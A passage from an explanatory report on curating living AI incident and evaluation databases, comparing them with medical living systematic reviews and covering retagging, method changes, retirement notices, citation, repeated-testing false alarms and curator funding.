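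Editors also fill in old records, but only when the evidence is already clear, when the missing field matters to an edit they are making, or as part of a planned audit. If an old record lists no system, it may be because nobody has checked which one was involved. A chart of chatbot incidents could rise partly because editors tag newer records more thoroughly.

The table follows an invented company, Acme AI, between two snapshots. Nobody adds an incident to the database in that time.

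| Change | Effect | Incidents with Acme AI as developer |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot of 1 March | | 40 |
| Editors merge "Acme AI Inc.", which has nine incidents, two of them already under "Acme AI" | +7 | 47 |
| Editors find Acme's chatbot listed as the developer of five other incidents and enter Acme AI instead | +5 | 52 |
| Court filings name Acme AI as the developer in three older incidents | +3 | 55 |
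| Editors withdraw an incident because AI wasn't involved | −1 | 54 |
| Snapshot of 1 September | | 54 |

Acme's total has risen by 35% because existing incidents were retagged, while the database as a whole has shrunk by one incident. A researcher can discover the retagging by comparing incident numbers, because all 54 of Acme's September incidents are already in the March snapshot. Applying September's tags to the March incidents that remain in the database gives Acme a total of 54 at both dates.

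### AIM's change of method

AIM's series may have a break in November 2024, when the OECD replaced its classifier and its definition of an incident. The OECD's archived description of the old method defines an incident as an unexpected or unintended event involving AI that results in harm, potential harm or "deviations from expected performance", so a malfunction that threatened nobody could qualify. The old definition of an AI system was broad enough to include a very simple statistical credit score.

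The old software looked for two names in the same sentence, such as Tesla and Autopilot, and estimated the probability that the sentence described an AI incident involving both. It could miss an incident if the article didn't name the product. The broader definition would have raised the older totals and the search for pairs of names would have lowered them, so it is unclear whether any break in the series would be a rise or a fall.

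The OECD is applying the new method to entries collected before November 2024. In early December 2026, more than two years after the change, the OECD still described this work as in progress in its methodology. Until the work is finished, older totals may mix the two methods, and two people who download the 2023 figures a few months apart may get different numbers.

Re-annotating old entries may not remove the break, because it can't recover incidents that the old classifier missed. Suppose 100 incidents happen in the month before the change and 100 in the month after. The old classifier finds 90 of the first 100 and adds 11 false ones. Re-annotation removes the false entries but leaves the total at 90. If the new models find 98 of the second 100, the chart shows a 9% rise even though the number of incidents stayed the same. To avoid this, the OECD would have to run the new method on all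 the old news as well as on the old entries.

The change in AIM's method matters for the OECD's finding that monthly incidents and hazards more than tripled between 2022 and 2025, because that finding compares counts from before and after the change. AIID grew at a similar pace without adopting AIM's method, so the change probably doesn't explain most of the increase. The OECD could measure the effect by running both methods on the same few months and publishing the two totals.

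### MIT's releases and Epoch's daily file

MIT's repository is easier to cite because the MIT AI Risk Initiative publishes numbered versions. If a paper cites Version 1, a reader can tell that its results predate the subdomain for multi-agent risks. The version number is also more reliable than the total, because outdated totals remain on some of the Initiative's pages. But new documents have to wait for the next release, and eight months passed between Versions 3 and 4.

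Epoch AI instead updates its downloadable file of models every day. Its sample code loads the file from a fixed address, so a researcher who runs the same code in June and December will analyse different data. Epoch's suggested citation includes the date of access, but a reader can't use that date to retrieve the file as it was then.

Epoch AI has also changed its threshold for counting a model as highly cited. In its *Epoch Database Guide*, last edited in February 2024, the threshold was more than 1,000 citations. By June 2026, the threshold in its documentation was 5,000, though its FAQ still gave the old figure.

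Epoch AI appears not to have logged the change. In May 2026, its changelog had three entries, from June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025, and none mentioned citations. The older guide's edit history doesn't mention a change either. Users therefore can't tell when the new threshold took effect, or whether Epoch removed the "notable" label from older models with between 1,000 and 5,000 citations. If it did, the number of notable models from 2015, for example, could have fallen because of the new threshold alone, even if Epoch had corrected no mistakes. The older guide also had no criterion for training cost, and the changelog doesn't show when Epoch added one.

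The changelog does record a new meaning for Epoch's confidence labels. In the older guide, "Confident" meant that the developers or other relevant sources had reported all the inputs to an estimate. Since June 2024, it has meant a 90% confidence interval. Researchers comparing a 2023 copy with a 2026 copy therefore can't assume that the labels mean the same thing in both.

When Epoch wrote the older guide, a script updated citation counts every month. A 2019 model that passes the citation threshold in 2026 could therefore raise the number of notable models for 2019, even if the rules stay the same and the original record was correct.

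Arena, the chatbot leaderboard formerly called LMArena, is updated frequently and has released the full history of its published leaderboards, covering almost three years and hundreds of models. A reader who finds an old ranking in a news article can check what the leaderboard showed at the time.

### When a record's premise fails

Some corrections remove the reason for having a record. Suppose a video appears to show a mayor taking a bribe. The mayor calls it a deepfake, a forensic report supports the claim, and AIID's editors record the deepfake as an incident that damaged the mayor's reputation. A court later finds that someone forged the report and that the video is genuine. AI played no part in the event, so it no longer meets AIID's criteria.

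Editors can then revise, reclassify or remove the record. Atherton and McGregor also try to limit the damage in advance. If people dispute whether a video is fake, the record's title should attribute the finding, for example with "Reportedly Identified as AI-Generated". Editors also shouldn't treat a detection tool's output alone as proof.

Their guidance on reversed reporting doesn't call for a public notice when an incident is removed. A merged incident's number redirects to the surviving record, but a reader who follows a citation to a removed incident may never learn why it was removed.

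AIM is less likely to catch the mistake. Its software writes the summary when it adds an entry and is unlikely to connect a much later article to that entry. The false deepfake entry would probably stay on the list, and the court's finding might appear as a separate event or not at all. The OECD's published method has no step for withdrawing an entry when later news contradicts it.

*Mizan* (2026), which tests language models in Iraqi Arabic, describes a better procedure. Its researchers noticed that two published results had a score near zero on one part of the test. One of the models had done worse than random guessing on that part and well on the other, which pointed to a technical fault. They retracted both results publicly, kept the revoked certificates on record and tested the models again. When they later improved their software and retested every model, they kept the earlier results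 and marked them as superseded. Incident curators could similarly leave a short explanation under the number of each withdrawn record.

### The end of Papers with Code

People who rely on someone else's measurements can lose access to them. Perspective API, a widely used tool for scoring toxicity, closes at the end of 2026. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool's results shifted after its operators retrained the model without announcing it.

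Papers with Code, launched in 2018, connected machine learning papers to their software and to tables of benchmark results. Authors and other users could add results, and many researchers used the site to find the best existing method for a task. According to *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026), the site joined Facebook AI in 2019 with a promise to remain a "neutral, open and free resource".

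In late July 2025, users found that the site's address redirected, without warning, to GitHub, a platform for sharing code. López-Moreno and colleagues argue that some of the information can't be fully recovered, including old benchmark tables and links to code that people other than the authors had contributed.

Less data may have been lost than some accounts suggest. The *paperswithcode Archive*, a public archive on Hugging Face, contains files from the end of July 2025, including evaluation tables and about 300,000 rows of links between papers and code. Much of the collection survived, though it is unclear whether every contributed link did.

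Users lost a service that people kept up to date. The archive is static, according to the online course provider Coursera, so it has no results from after July 2025. Hugging Face is the official successor, but its leaderboards accept only models that are publicly available on its platform and work with its testing software. Papers with Code accepted results from anywhere, including from companies that published a score without releasing the model, and had a tool that automatically extracted tables from papers.

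The closure also affected other databases. Epoch's data page lists Papers with Code among the sources its staff used to find models, so the staff have lost one way of finding new models.

### The retirement of the Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ranked freely downloadable language models by running the same tests on all of them with public software. It stopped accepting submissions on 13 March 2025. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), its creators explained that models had improved at reasoning and at acting as agents, which its six benchmarks didn't test.

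The results are still available. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page lists the leaderboard as an archived project, with more than 11,000 models tested since 2023. The data for the second version has about 4,580 rows, and Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* has about 7,260 for the first. The sum, about 11,840, is consistent with the stated total.

Users couldn't always find data that had been kept. After the second version replaced the first in 2024, a user wrote in *Archive of the last leaderboard* that they relied heavily on the old results and couldn't find them. A reply said that the blog and documentation both gave the location. The user had apparently expected a link on the leaderboard itself.

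In a March 2025 post on Hugging Face, burtenshaw announced the leaderboard's final closure and recommended several others, including Chatbot Arena. A user replied with a different complaint, that small developers now had nowhere to compare their own models with everyone else's. An archive can't solve that problem because it can't score new models.

For research on past models, though, a closed leaderboard can be more convenient than a live one, because everyone works from the same final data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* used the results as a finished dataset. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) included the leaderboard in its analysis of how benchmarks treat the answer "I don't know", and noted that updates had stopped.

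A retirement notice, a public statement that curators have stopped updating a database, helps users avoid mistaking old results for current ones. The research organisation Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) posted one in advance on its *Leaderboards* page, which gave researchers time to save what they needed. Ai2 said it would archive the site in mid-May 2025, keep past results visible and accept no new submissions.

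Part of a living database can also stop being updated while the rest continues. CSET's annotators stopped coding AIID's incidents in 2024, so a chart that relies on their harm categories would show few or no recent incidents. Curators should put retirement notices on discontinued sets of categories as well as on discontinued databases.

### How to cite a living database

A citation should let a reader find the same number even if the curators have since changed the data or closed the site. The citation needs four pieces of information. The examples again use the invented Acme AI.

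| Information | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot date | AIID backup of 1 September 2026 | The reader may use data that editors have since corrected |
| Rule version | The version and date of the editors' guide in force then | The reader may apply a different definition of an incident |
| Query | Acme AI as developer; all incident dates; issues excluded | The reader may include incidents in which Acme only used the system |
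| Code | The script that counted the incidents, with a list of their numbers | The reader may remove duplicates differently |

Our World in Data does part of this well for its chart of AIID's incidents. Its suggested citation, retrieved on 17 April 2026, links to a copy of the chart archived on 4 March. Our World in Data also discloses that it got the figures through the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University. But it doesn't say when the AI Index took them from AIID, so a reader who wanted to recount the incidents wouldn't know which AIID snapshot to use.

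Researchers who use Epoch's data on models should save the file they download and publish it with their analysis. Epoch's licence allows this if they credit Epoch. Atherton and McGregor recommend that a claim about a single AIID incident cite both the incident page and the reports behind it. The reports may still be available if editors later merge or remove the record.

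## Methods from living systematic reviews

Medical researchers also have to keep published findings up to date. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* (Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues, 2026) reports that study results typically take 2.5 to 6.5 years to reach a systematic review. Within two years of publication, 23% of reviews lack evidence that could change their conclusions.

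*Living Systematic Reviews* (2014), the proposal that started the field, called for online summaries that researchers would update as new studies appeared. A conventional review takes intense work every few years, while a living one takes moderate, continuous work. AI curators already work this way, but medical reviewers have written down more of the rules, and other researchers have checked how often those reviewers follow them.

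### When a review should be living

Cochrane (2019), an international network that produces systematic reviews, advises its reviewers to make a review living only if it meets three conditions:

1. The question is a priority for people who have to make decisions.
2. The existing evidence leaves important uncertainty.
3. New evidence is likely to appear and could change the conclusions.

A drug that many large, consistent trials have already tested fails the second condition. A neglected treatment that nobody is studying fails the third.

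Cochrane also asks whether the team can sustain the work, which requires a project manager, a search expert and at least two people to screen new studies every month. Parts of the 2019 guidance may be out of date, because Cochrane announced its handbook's first chapter on living reviews on 10 November 2026, according to its *For authors* and *We change lives*.

The three conditions apply to a single question, but an AI incident database covers many. Another deepfake investment scam adds little to what AIID's readers already know, while a few well-documented failures of AI agents could change what a safety team does. Curators could use the conditions to decide which kinds of incident to search for regularly.

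### From protocol to retirement

Reviewers first write a protocol that sets out the question, the kinds of study they will include and how they will analyse them. They register or publish it before starting the review so that they can't quietly choose rules that favour a particular answer. In a living review, the protocol also covers how often they will search for new studies, when they will update the review and when they will stop updating it.

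*Efficacy, safety and policy implications of anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies for Alzheimer’s disease*, a protocol from July 2026, schedules a search every six months, or sooner if a regulator approves one of the drugs or a pivotal trial appears. Two people will independently screen the titles and abstracts and then the full texts, because one person working alone is more likely to miss an eligible study.

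Reviewers then assess each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that its design or conduct distorted the result. For example, patients who know they are getting a new drug may report feeling better for that reason alone. Reviewers also rate their certainty in the evidence as a whole, usually with GRADE, a system with four levels from "high" to "very low". They lower the rating if the studies are biased, too small, inconsistent or only indirectly relevant.

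Risk-of-bias ratings, much like incident counts, depend on the rules used to produce them. Natarajan and colleagues describe a living review of psoriasis treatments whose reviewers switched to a revised tool for assessing bias. Of the trials assessed for serious side effects, 60% moved to a different risk-of-bias category.

Finding a new study doesn't always lead to a new version of the review. Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review*, describe how they maintain a Cochrane review of e-cigarettes as an aid to quitting smoking. Each monthly search has one of three outcomes:

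- They find nothing new.
- They find new studies that wouldn't change the conclusions. They extract the data and tell readers about the studies.
- They find studies that could change a conclusion, change its certainty or extend the review to a new group, such as pregnant women. They start a full update.

Once an update is under way, review teams interrupt it only for evidence that would change a critical result, such as a new sign of serious harm. Without this rule, a team in a busy field might never finish an update.

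The last step is to retire the review from living mode. Butler and colleagues cite a review of delayed antibiotic prescriptions whose monthly searches began in May 2017 and stopped in August 2022 because the evidence had become reasonably certain. The review remained available after the searches stopped.

### What PRISMA-LSR adds

PRISMA is a widely used checklist of what a systematic review should report. *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)* (Akl, Khabsa and colleagues, 2024) added 29 smaller elements and four new items for living reviews. The new items cover changes to the methods, changes to the results, each version's authors and their roles, and the schedule for searches, updates and retiring the review.

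The extension also recommends a status notice between versions. It should show whether the review is ongoing or retired, when the team last searched, and which eligible studies the team has found but not yet added. A similar notice on AIM could show how much of the archive the OECD has re-annotated.

Akl and colleagues also ask reviewers to report whether they applied a new method to studies already in the review. They give examples of good reporting for other elements of their guidance but found none for this one. AI curators therefore can't copy an established medical practice when they change a threshold or a classifier.

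PRISMA-LSR is a reporting standard, so a poor review can still comply with it. For example, a team with no plan for retiring its review meets the retirement element by saying so.

### Why repeated testing causes false alarms

Reviewers who test for an effect after every update are more likely to find one that isn't real. Researchers often call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. If a treatment has no effect, a single test therefore has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and each further test raises the overall chance.

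The table shows the probability of at least one false alarm if the same amount of new data arrives before each test.

| Number of tests | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |

Five tests on separate data would have a 23% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁵). The chance is lower in a living review because each test reuses the earlier data, so its result tends to resemble the previous one.

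*Accumulation Bias in meta-analysis* quotes a warning from Simmonds, Salanti, McKenzie and Elliott that the risk rises rapidly with more updates. It also discusses a related problem. Researchers may decide whether to run another trial based on the results so far, so the number of trials in a review may depend on what the early ones found.

The simplest correction is a stricter significance threshold. With five equally spaced tests, a threshold of about 1.6% for each test keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. Natarajan and colleagues report that reviewers most often use trial sequential analysis, a more flexible method that also reduces the risk of missing a real effect. They add that a correction may be unnecessary if a review only summarises the current evidence, but it can matter if a result automatically leads to a decision.

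The same applies to AI dashboards. An analyst who tested every month for an unusual rise in each of the OECD's 14 incident themes would run 168 tests a year and could expect about eight false alarms at the 5% threshold, even if nothing had changed. If the analyst then wrote only about the themes that had "surged", they would mostly be reporting random variation.

### How often living reviews stay alive

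Many reviews labelled "living" are rarely updated. *The life and death of living systematic reviews* (Akl, El Khoury and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 76 living reviews and found a median of two versions each, although one had 19. Only 19 reviews had both a stated schedule and at least one update. Eight of these (42%) had gone more than three times their planned interval without a new version. None of the 76 had a retirement notice in its latest version.

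The survey's search ended in April 2021, when many COVID-19 reviews were less than a year old, so some had had little time to produce a second version. The missed schedules are stronger evidence of a problem. When teams did publish updates, the typical interval was only 12% longer than planned. This suggests that teams often keep roughly to schedule and then stop, so past punctuality is a poor guide to whether a review is still being updated.

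Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive*, found a similar pattern in 97 living reviews of COVID-19. Only 34 had been updated by November 2022. The share updated was 78% for reviews first published in the first half of 2020, but 32% for those from the first half of 2021. No review team had clearly said that its review was over.

Cochrane's own reviews did somewhat better. *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) examined all 25 of Cochrane's living reviews of COVID-19 in June 2023. Thirteen had never been updated, eight had been updated once, and four had been updated more than once.

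De Silva and colleagues then compared 16 of the reviews with an Australian guideline team's list of randomised trials. Of the 241 trials that seemed relevant, the reviews had missed 119, or about half. Most of these came out after the latest version of the review, but 49 appeared while the review was waiting for publication. The review teams generally thought that their conclusions still held. They may have been right, but readers couldn't check, because only one of the 20 reviews still in living mode gave them access to studies found after publication.

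Compliance with Cochrane's guidance is also weak. *Compliance with existing standards* (Golob, Leinberger-Jabari and colleagues, July 2026) compared 23 Cochrane living reviews with 23 non-Cochrane ones chosen at random. Ten of the Cochrane reviews clearly met all three conditions for becoming a living review, and six followed all the guidance on methods. None of the non-Cochrane reviews clearly met all three conditions or followed all the guidance. In a smaller sample from 2025 and early 2026, one of five non-Cochrane reviews did both.

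Golob and colleagues relied on what each review explicitly reported, so a team could fail by leaving out something it had done. *What does it mean to be ‘living’*, a summary from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, points out that Cochrane didn't write its guidance as a test of compliance. But most of these reviews didn't report fully following the method, even though it was published. A similar guide for AI databases would probably have little effect unless someone checked whether curators used it.

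### Why some teams stopped and one kept going

The e-cigarette review is an exception. Its team completed 30 monthly searches and three full updates after it became a living review in 2020. The searches run automatically, so holidays don't delay them, and two people screen the results within a week. Three researchers meet weekly to keep the work on schedule. Cancer Research UK funds the review, and the team uses surveys and focus groups to help decide whether people still need it.

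The teams that De Silva and colleagues interviewed had lost many of these advantages. As the pandemic eased, clinicians went back to their usual jobs and funding ended. Some teams had too many poor-quality studies to screen, and one retired its review because new studies kept repeating old ones without improving the answer.

Publishers caused delays too. Within three months of submission, Cochrane had published 18 of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021, but none of the 13 submitted later. By the time a review came out, its authors could already be working on the next version. They also had no easy way to tell readers of the Cochrane Library that a review was no longer living.

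AI curators have an advantage here because they control their own websites and can publish a correction the same day. They still face the same problems with workload and motivation. Searches for Heron and colleagues' living review of asymptomatic COVID-19 infections returned 89 records in March 2020 and 4,213 in February 2021. Their core team of seven couldn't keep up, so they recruited 20 volunteers. An incident database could be similarly overwhelmed if AI agents began causing many small failures.

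### Applying the steps to AI databases

The table compares current practice with the medical steps. The time estimates are rough and assume one minute to screen an item and five minutes to code or rate one.

| Step | Who does it | Who doesn't, or does so only partly | Cost of closing the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish rules and log changes | MIT registered a protocol; AIID dates its editors' guide | Epoch appears not to have logged its new citation threshold | Under an hour per change |
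| Search on a schedule | AIM searches daily and Epoch weekly | MIT's additions since its first release came from suggestions | About 130 hours for one person to screen as many records as MIT did in 2024 |
| Have two people judge each item | CSET did so for AIID's incidents until 2024 | One person codes each risk in MIT's repository | About 145 hours to code all 1,725 risks again |
| Rate the evidence | Epoch gives each record a confidence label | The OECD doesn't verify AIM's news articles | About 75 hours a month for AIM's 900 new entries |
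| Explain changed results | MIT publishes numbered releases | AIID's guide doesn't call for a notice when editors remove an incident | A few minutes per removal |
| Announce retirement | Ai2 gave notice before closing its leaderboards | Papers with Code closed without warning | A day or two, plus storage |

The steps that explain changes to readers are the easiest and require no new evidence. Full double screening is realistic for MIT's repository but not for the OECD's AIM. If two people each spent a minute on each of AIM's 1,000 daily events, they would need a combined 33 hours for every day of news, so the OECD would have to check a sample instead.

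### A protocol for voice-clone scams

An incident database could start with one narrow question. Voice-clone scams are a good subject because banks and police need to know about them, new cases keep appearing, and AIID and the OECD differ in how they classify scams that were stopped. The figures in this protocol are invented.

1. **Question.** How many publicly documented scams each month allegedly involved an AI-generated voice, and in how many did the victim lose money?
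2. **Criteria.** Curators include an event if a source identifies a target, an approximate date and the alleged use of a synthetic voice. They exclude general warnings and surveys, and they count stopped scams separately from losses.
3. **Search.** On the first working day of each month, software runs the same queries in six languages on a news index and on police websites.
4. **Screening.** Two people independently judge each result, and a third settles disagreements.
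5. **Evidence.** Curators rate the evidence that AI was involved as strong, moderate or weak.
6. **Publication.** They release new records monthly and a full analysis every six months.

The evidence rating is especially important for these scams because fraudsters were pretending to be people's relatives long before voice cloning existed. A victim's belief that the caller sounded like her grandson is therefore weak evidence that the caller used AI, and a forensic examination of a recording would be stronger evidence.

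Before launch, someone who didn't write the queries tests the search by collecting 60 known cases from other sources, such as court records and fraud charities, and checking how many it finds. Natarajan and colleagues describe a medical project that shows why this matters. Three teams searched for trials of long COVID treatments, and all three searches found only about a quarter of the trials.

Suppose the search finds 28 of 30 English-language cases and 23 of 30 in other languages. Its overall recall is 51 out of 60, or 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 92%. But recall is 93% in English and 77% in other languages. If the protocol requires at least 80% in both groups, the curators have to improve the non-English queries. They then rerun the new queries on the previous year's news, because otherwise the extra cases found by the better search would look like a rise in non-English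 scams.

Every quarter, a second coder codes 50 incidents without seeing the first coder's answers. The curators publish the coders' agreement on each field, measured by Cohen's kappa. If kappa falls below 0.6, they rewrite the instructions and test them on 50 different incidents.

The protocol also needs a trigger for an early analysis. Suppose about ten scams a month normally lead to a loss, and the cases are independent. There would then be 16 or more such cases by chance in about 4.9% of months, so a trigger of 16 would have a 45% chance of causing at least one false alarm in a year. With a trigger of 20, that chance falls to about 4%.

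The stricter trigger is slower to detect a real increase. If the true average rose to 15 a month, the count would reach 20 in only about one month in eight. The six-monthly analysis would catch such an increase, because about 90 cases instead of the usual 60 would be hard to attribute to chance. Real cases cluster, since one gang can make many calls, so the curators should check the trigger against past data before they rely on it.

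The curators retire the project if they miss two monthly searches in a row, if they have less than three months' funding left, or if an annual review finds that nobody is using the results. They then publish the reason, the date of the last search, a list of unprocessed cases and a final snapshot. Setting aside money for this at the start matters because a team that has run out can't pay anyone to close the database properly.

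With 300 search results and 40 new incidents a month, the work for one type of incident might take about 60 hours, more than a third of a full-time job. Two people would each screen every result at two minutes per result, taking 20 hours in total, and coding the incidents at half an hour each would take another 20. The second coder, search tests and management would take the rest. For comparison, authors in a group of pilot medical reviews reported spending between five minutes and 32 hours a month each.

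### Using language models to screen

Language models could reduce the work of screening studies. Natarajan and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4o screened titles and abstracts for a living review. With refined instructions, it kept every study that people later confirmed as eligible, and in simulations it would have cut the workload by 65% to 85%.

The model did less well when compared with the first stage of human screening, keeping between 58% and 100% of the abstracts that people had passed, depending on the update. People would have rejected many of those studies after reading the full text, so this matters less than it seems. The perfect score is also limited, because a study could count as eligible only if human screeners had passed it first. The test therefore couldn't show whether the model also missed studies that people had missed.

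Models can also check each other's data extraction. In another test, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus gave matching answers for 87% of items, and 94% of those answers were correct. When the models disagreed, having each critique the other's answers raised accuracy from 40–50% to 76%. If the 94% and 76% rates held throughout, about 92% of all answers would be correct. People could concentrate on the 13% of items where the models disagreed, though they would still miss mistakes the models agreed on.

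These models are old by late 2026 standards, and newer ones may well do better. Medical abstracts are also easier to screen than news, because they usually state what the researchers did and to whom. Across 24 studies of AI tools for living reviews, average recall was about 96%, but precision ranged from 0.2% to 100%. A tool with high recall and very low precision finds nearly everything relevant, but people must discard almost all of its results.

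One platform's developers checked a sample of the records it had rejected and found no mistakes. The OECD could do the same for AIM, but it would need a large sample. AIM's software rejects about 29,000 events a month. If people checked 300 of these and found no missed incidents or hazards, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, AIM would miss about 290 incidents and hazards a month, compared with the 900 or so it adds.

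### What doesn't transfer

Medical reviewers can often combine their studies because each one estimates the same quantity, such as how much a treatment raises the chance of quitting smoking. In the simplest method, they give each estimate *y* a weight *w* equal to one divided by the square of its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty:

combined estimate = Σ(*w* × *y*) / Σ*w*

A meta-analysis gives more weight to large, precise trials, and each new trial makes the combined estimate more precise. An incident record describes one event, with no effect estimate, no comparison group and usually no exposure figure, so adding more records wouldn't bring an analyst closer to the rate of harm.

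Combining results can fail in medicine too. Heron and colleagues reviewed studies on the share of infections without symptoms, and the results differed more from one another with every update. By the fifth version, the researchers had stopped publishing a single combined figure and instead gave the range covering the middle half of the results, with a prediction of where a future study's result might fall. Curators of AI risk evidence could present uncertain estimates the same way.

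The unit of evidence is also more settled in medicine. Reviewers rarely disagree about whether they are looking at one trial or five, though they may disagree about whether a trial is good enough to include. AI curators still disagree about whether a campaign of deepfakes counts as one incident or many, which a search protocol cannot resolve.

The biggest difference between medical reviews and AI risk databases is what reviewers know about missing evidence. Drug companies also have reasons to hide bad results, but researchers usually have to register a clinical trial before it begins. A reviewer can look up a finished trial and ask why its results haven't appeared, as Butler and colleagues do when a registered study reaches its completion date. De Silva and colleagues could count 119 missing trials because someone else had a nearly complete list of trials.

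No comparable register exists for AI companies' internal tests or for failures that only the company has seen. Even if curators searched the public record perfectly, they would still not know what share of incidents it contains. Following all of PRISMA-LSR would make an incident database more transparent but would not solve this problem.

Some AI questions suit an ordinary living review. If several teams run randomised trials of whether an AI tutor improves children's test scores, reviewers can combine the results as they would for drug trials. They would need to record which model each team used, since a trial of an obsolete model is only indirect evidence about its successor.

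### A nearer model in the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is a closer model than a medical review for questions that mix experiments, incidents and expert judgement. It assesses the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and more than 100 experts contribute. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

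The International AI Safety Report added two shorter Key Updates between its annual editions because AI was changing too quickly for an annual report. The October 2025 update covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk. The November update covered technical safeguards and how companies manage risk. Publishing these updates made it possible to revise the subjects that had changed most without reopening the whole report.

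The report doesn't need a common effect size because it weighs different kinds of evidence in prose. It can discuss a benchmark result alongside a cyberattack and explain why neither is enough to establish how dangerous a model is. It can also use an incident count as one piece of evidence and state the count's limits.

The weakness of this approach is that readers have to trust the experts' choice of sources. They don't work from a registered search with fixed inclusion criteria, so outsiders can't repeat the selection or find out which studies the experts rejected. Having many contributors with different views makes a one-sided selection less likely, but outsiders still can't check for one.

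The report could borrow the parts of a living review that don't depend on combining numbers. For each main conclusion, the writers could publish the date of the last search, a certainty rating and a note on what has changed since the previous edition. De Silva and colleagues recommend a format that *Annals of Internal Medicine* used during the pandemic, with a short alert when new evidence left the conclusions unchanged and a major update when it changed them. Short alerts would be useful in AI policy too, because a minister's adviser who sees a dramatic new incident needs to know whether it changes the experts' assessment.

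## Who pays for curation and what control follows

Employing second coders, searching every month and retiring a database in an orderly way all cost money, and curators of AI databases cover these costs in different ways. Epoch AI has received tens of millions of dollars from one philanthropic funder, while AIID relies on two editors and engineers from another organisation. Several curators also depend on companies whose products they record or test.

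### How AIID pays its bills

In January 2026, AIID's executive director publicly appealed for money in *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026). McGregor explained that the database had always run on a tight budget, but hosting costs had jumped in December, when traffic exceeded what its servers could handle for free. In November alone, visitors had downloaded enough data to copy the whole database nearly 80,000 times.

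The appeal gives no dollar figure for hosting or the total budget, and tax records don't provide one either. Granted AI's *Responsible AI Collaborative* gives the Collaborative's total assets and annual income as $1 each, apparently because a separate charity, the Players Philanthropy Fund, handles its money and reports its expenses. Cause IQ, which compiles data on non-profits, lists no full-time employees for the Collaborative.

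Besides hosting, the Collaborative needs money to add and label incidents, fix its software and develop its methods. UL Research Institutes, a non-profit that studies safety, supplies much of the engineering. UL Research Institutes' *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents* explains that its Digital Safety Research Institute (DSRI) develops AIID's code, while the Collaborative remains responsible for the data.

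McGregor doubted that philanthropic money suited maintenance, but he gave no reason and invited readers to contact him if he was wrong. Foundations may prefer to fund new projects for a few years, while a database needs editors and servers indefinitely. Epoch AI is a counterexample, because most of its grants are for general support, which it can spend on upkeep.

AIID turned instead to the governance, risk and compliance (GRC) industry, which sells companies software and advice for managing risks and following rules. Some companies were already buying adverts on Google searches for AIID's web address, and McGregor suggested that they sponsor the database directly. He announced a one-year trial with a small group of sponsors, led by Trustible, which sells an AI governance platform. Sponsors would get "direct input into the development of the database", early access to data and a chance to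 promote their brands.

The appeal doesn't define "direct input". It could mean requesting a new download format or pressing editors to record the kinds of incidents that worry a sponsor's customers. A firm that sells protection against AI failures has an interest in making those failures look common.

AIID's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) offers some protection by requiring any taxonomy that AIID adopts to be vendor-neutral, but it doesn't cover incident selection or AIID's blog. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026), published on that blog in August, presents a method that Trustible developed for linking past incidents to current uses of AI. The post identifies Trustible as a sponsor, so readers can take that into account. Nothing suggests that Trustible has influenced an incident record.

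### What the other curators disclose

Epoch AI's *Our Funding* is the most detailed account. It lists donations of $70,000 or more, and those with a stated amount total about $50.1 million between June 2022 and October 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $47.8 million of this, or 96%. Epoch also lists work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, but doesn't say how much they paid.

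METR names many donors without giving amounts. It doesn't accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses a significant amount of free model access from those companies. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced an award shared with the research organisation RAND. METR's share was reportedly about $17 million of the $38 million.

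The OECD credits the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation with supporting AIM, but doesn't say how much it gave. AIAAIC has disclosed less. Influence (2021), a public relations magazine, described it as an independent, non-profit initiative. beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies* reproduces a notice restricting some of AIAAIC's data to "Premium Members". Artificial Analysis names its investors but not the size of their stakes.

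Dashes in the table again mark unconfirmed values.

| Curator | Legal form | People | Main funders and published amounts | Who decides on an entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI Collaborative (AIID) | Tax-exempt US organisation | Two incident editors; engineers from UL Research Institutes | UL Research Institutes (engineering), sponsors and donors; amounts undisclosed | The incident editors |
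| AIAAIC | Calls itself a non-profit initiative; legal form — | Charlie Pownall; others — | — | AIAAIC, under its user guide |
| OECD (AIM) | Intergovernmental organisation | OECD staff and an expert group | Member countries; McGovern Foundation, amount undisclosed | Software, under the OECD's rules |
| MIT FutureTech (MIT AI Risk Repository) | University research group | Researchers; a company, Arcola AI, runs the incident tracker's classifier | — | The research team |
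| Epoch AI | US non-profit | Staff; number — | Coefficient Giving, $47.8 million since 2022 | Epoch's staff |
| METR | US non-profit | More than 30 staff | Donations; about $17 million through the Audacious Project | METR's staff |
| Artificial Analysis | Company | Founders and staff; number — | Investors, including Nat Friedman and Andrew Ng; amounts undisclosed | The company |

None of the seven has a well-known outside body that can overrule an entry. AIID has its own board. But according to the AI Incident Database, one board member, Kristian Hammond, founded a research centre that Underwriters Laboratories funded, so the board isn't entirely separate from AIID's main source of engineering help.

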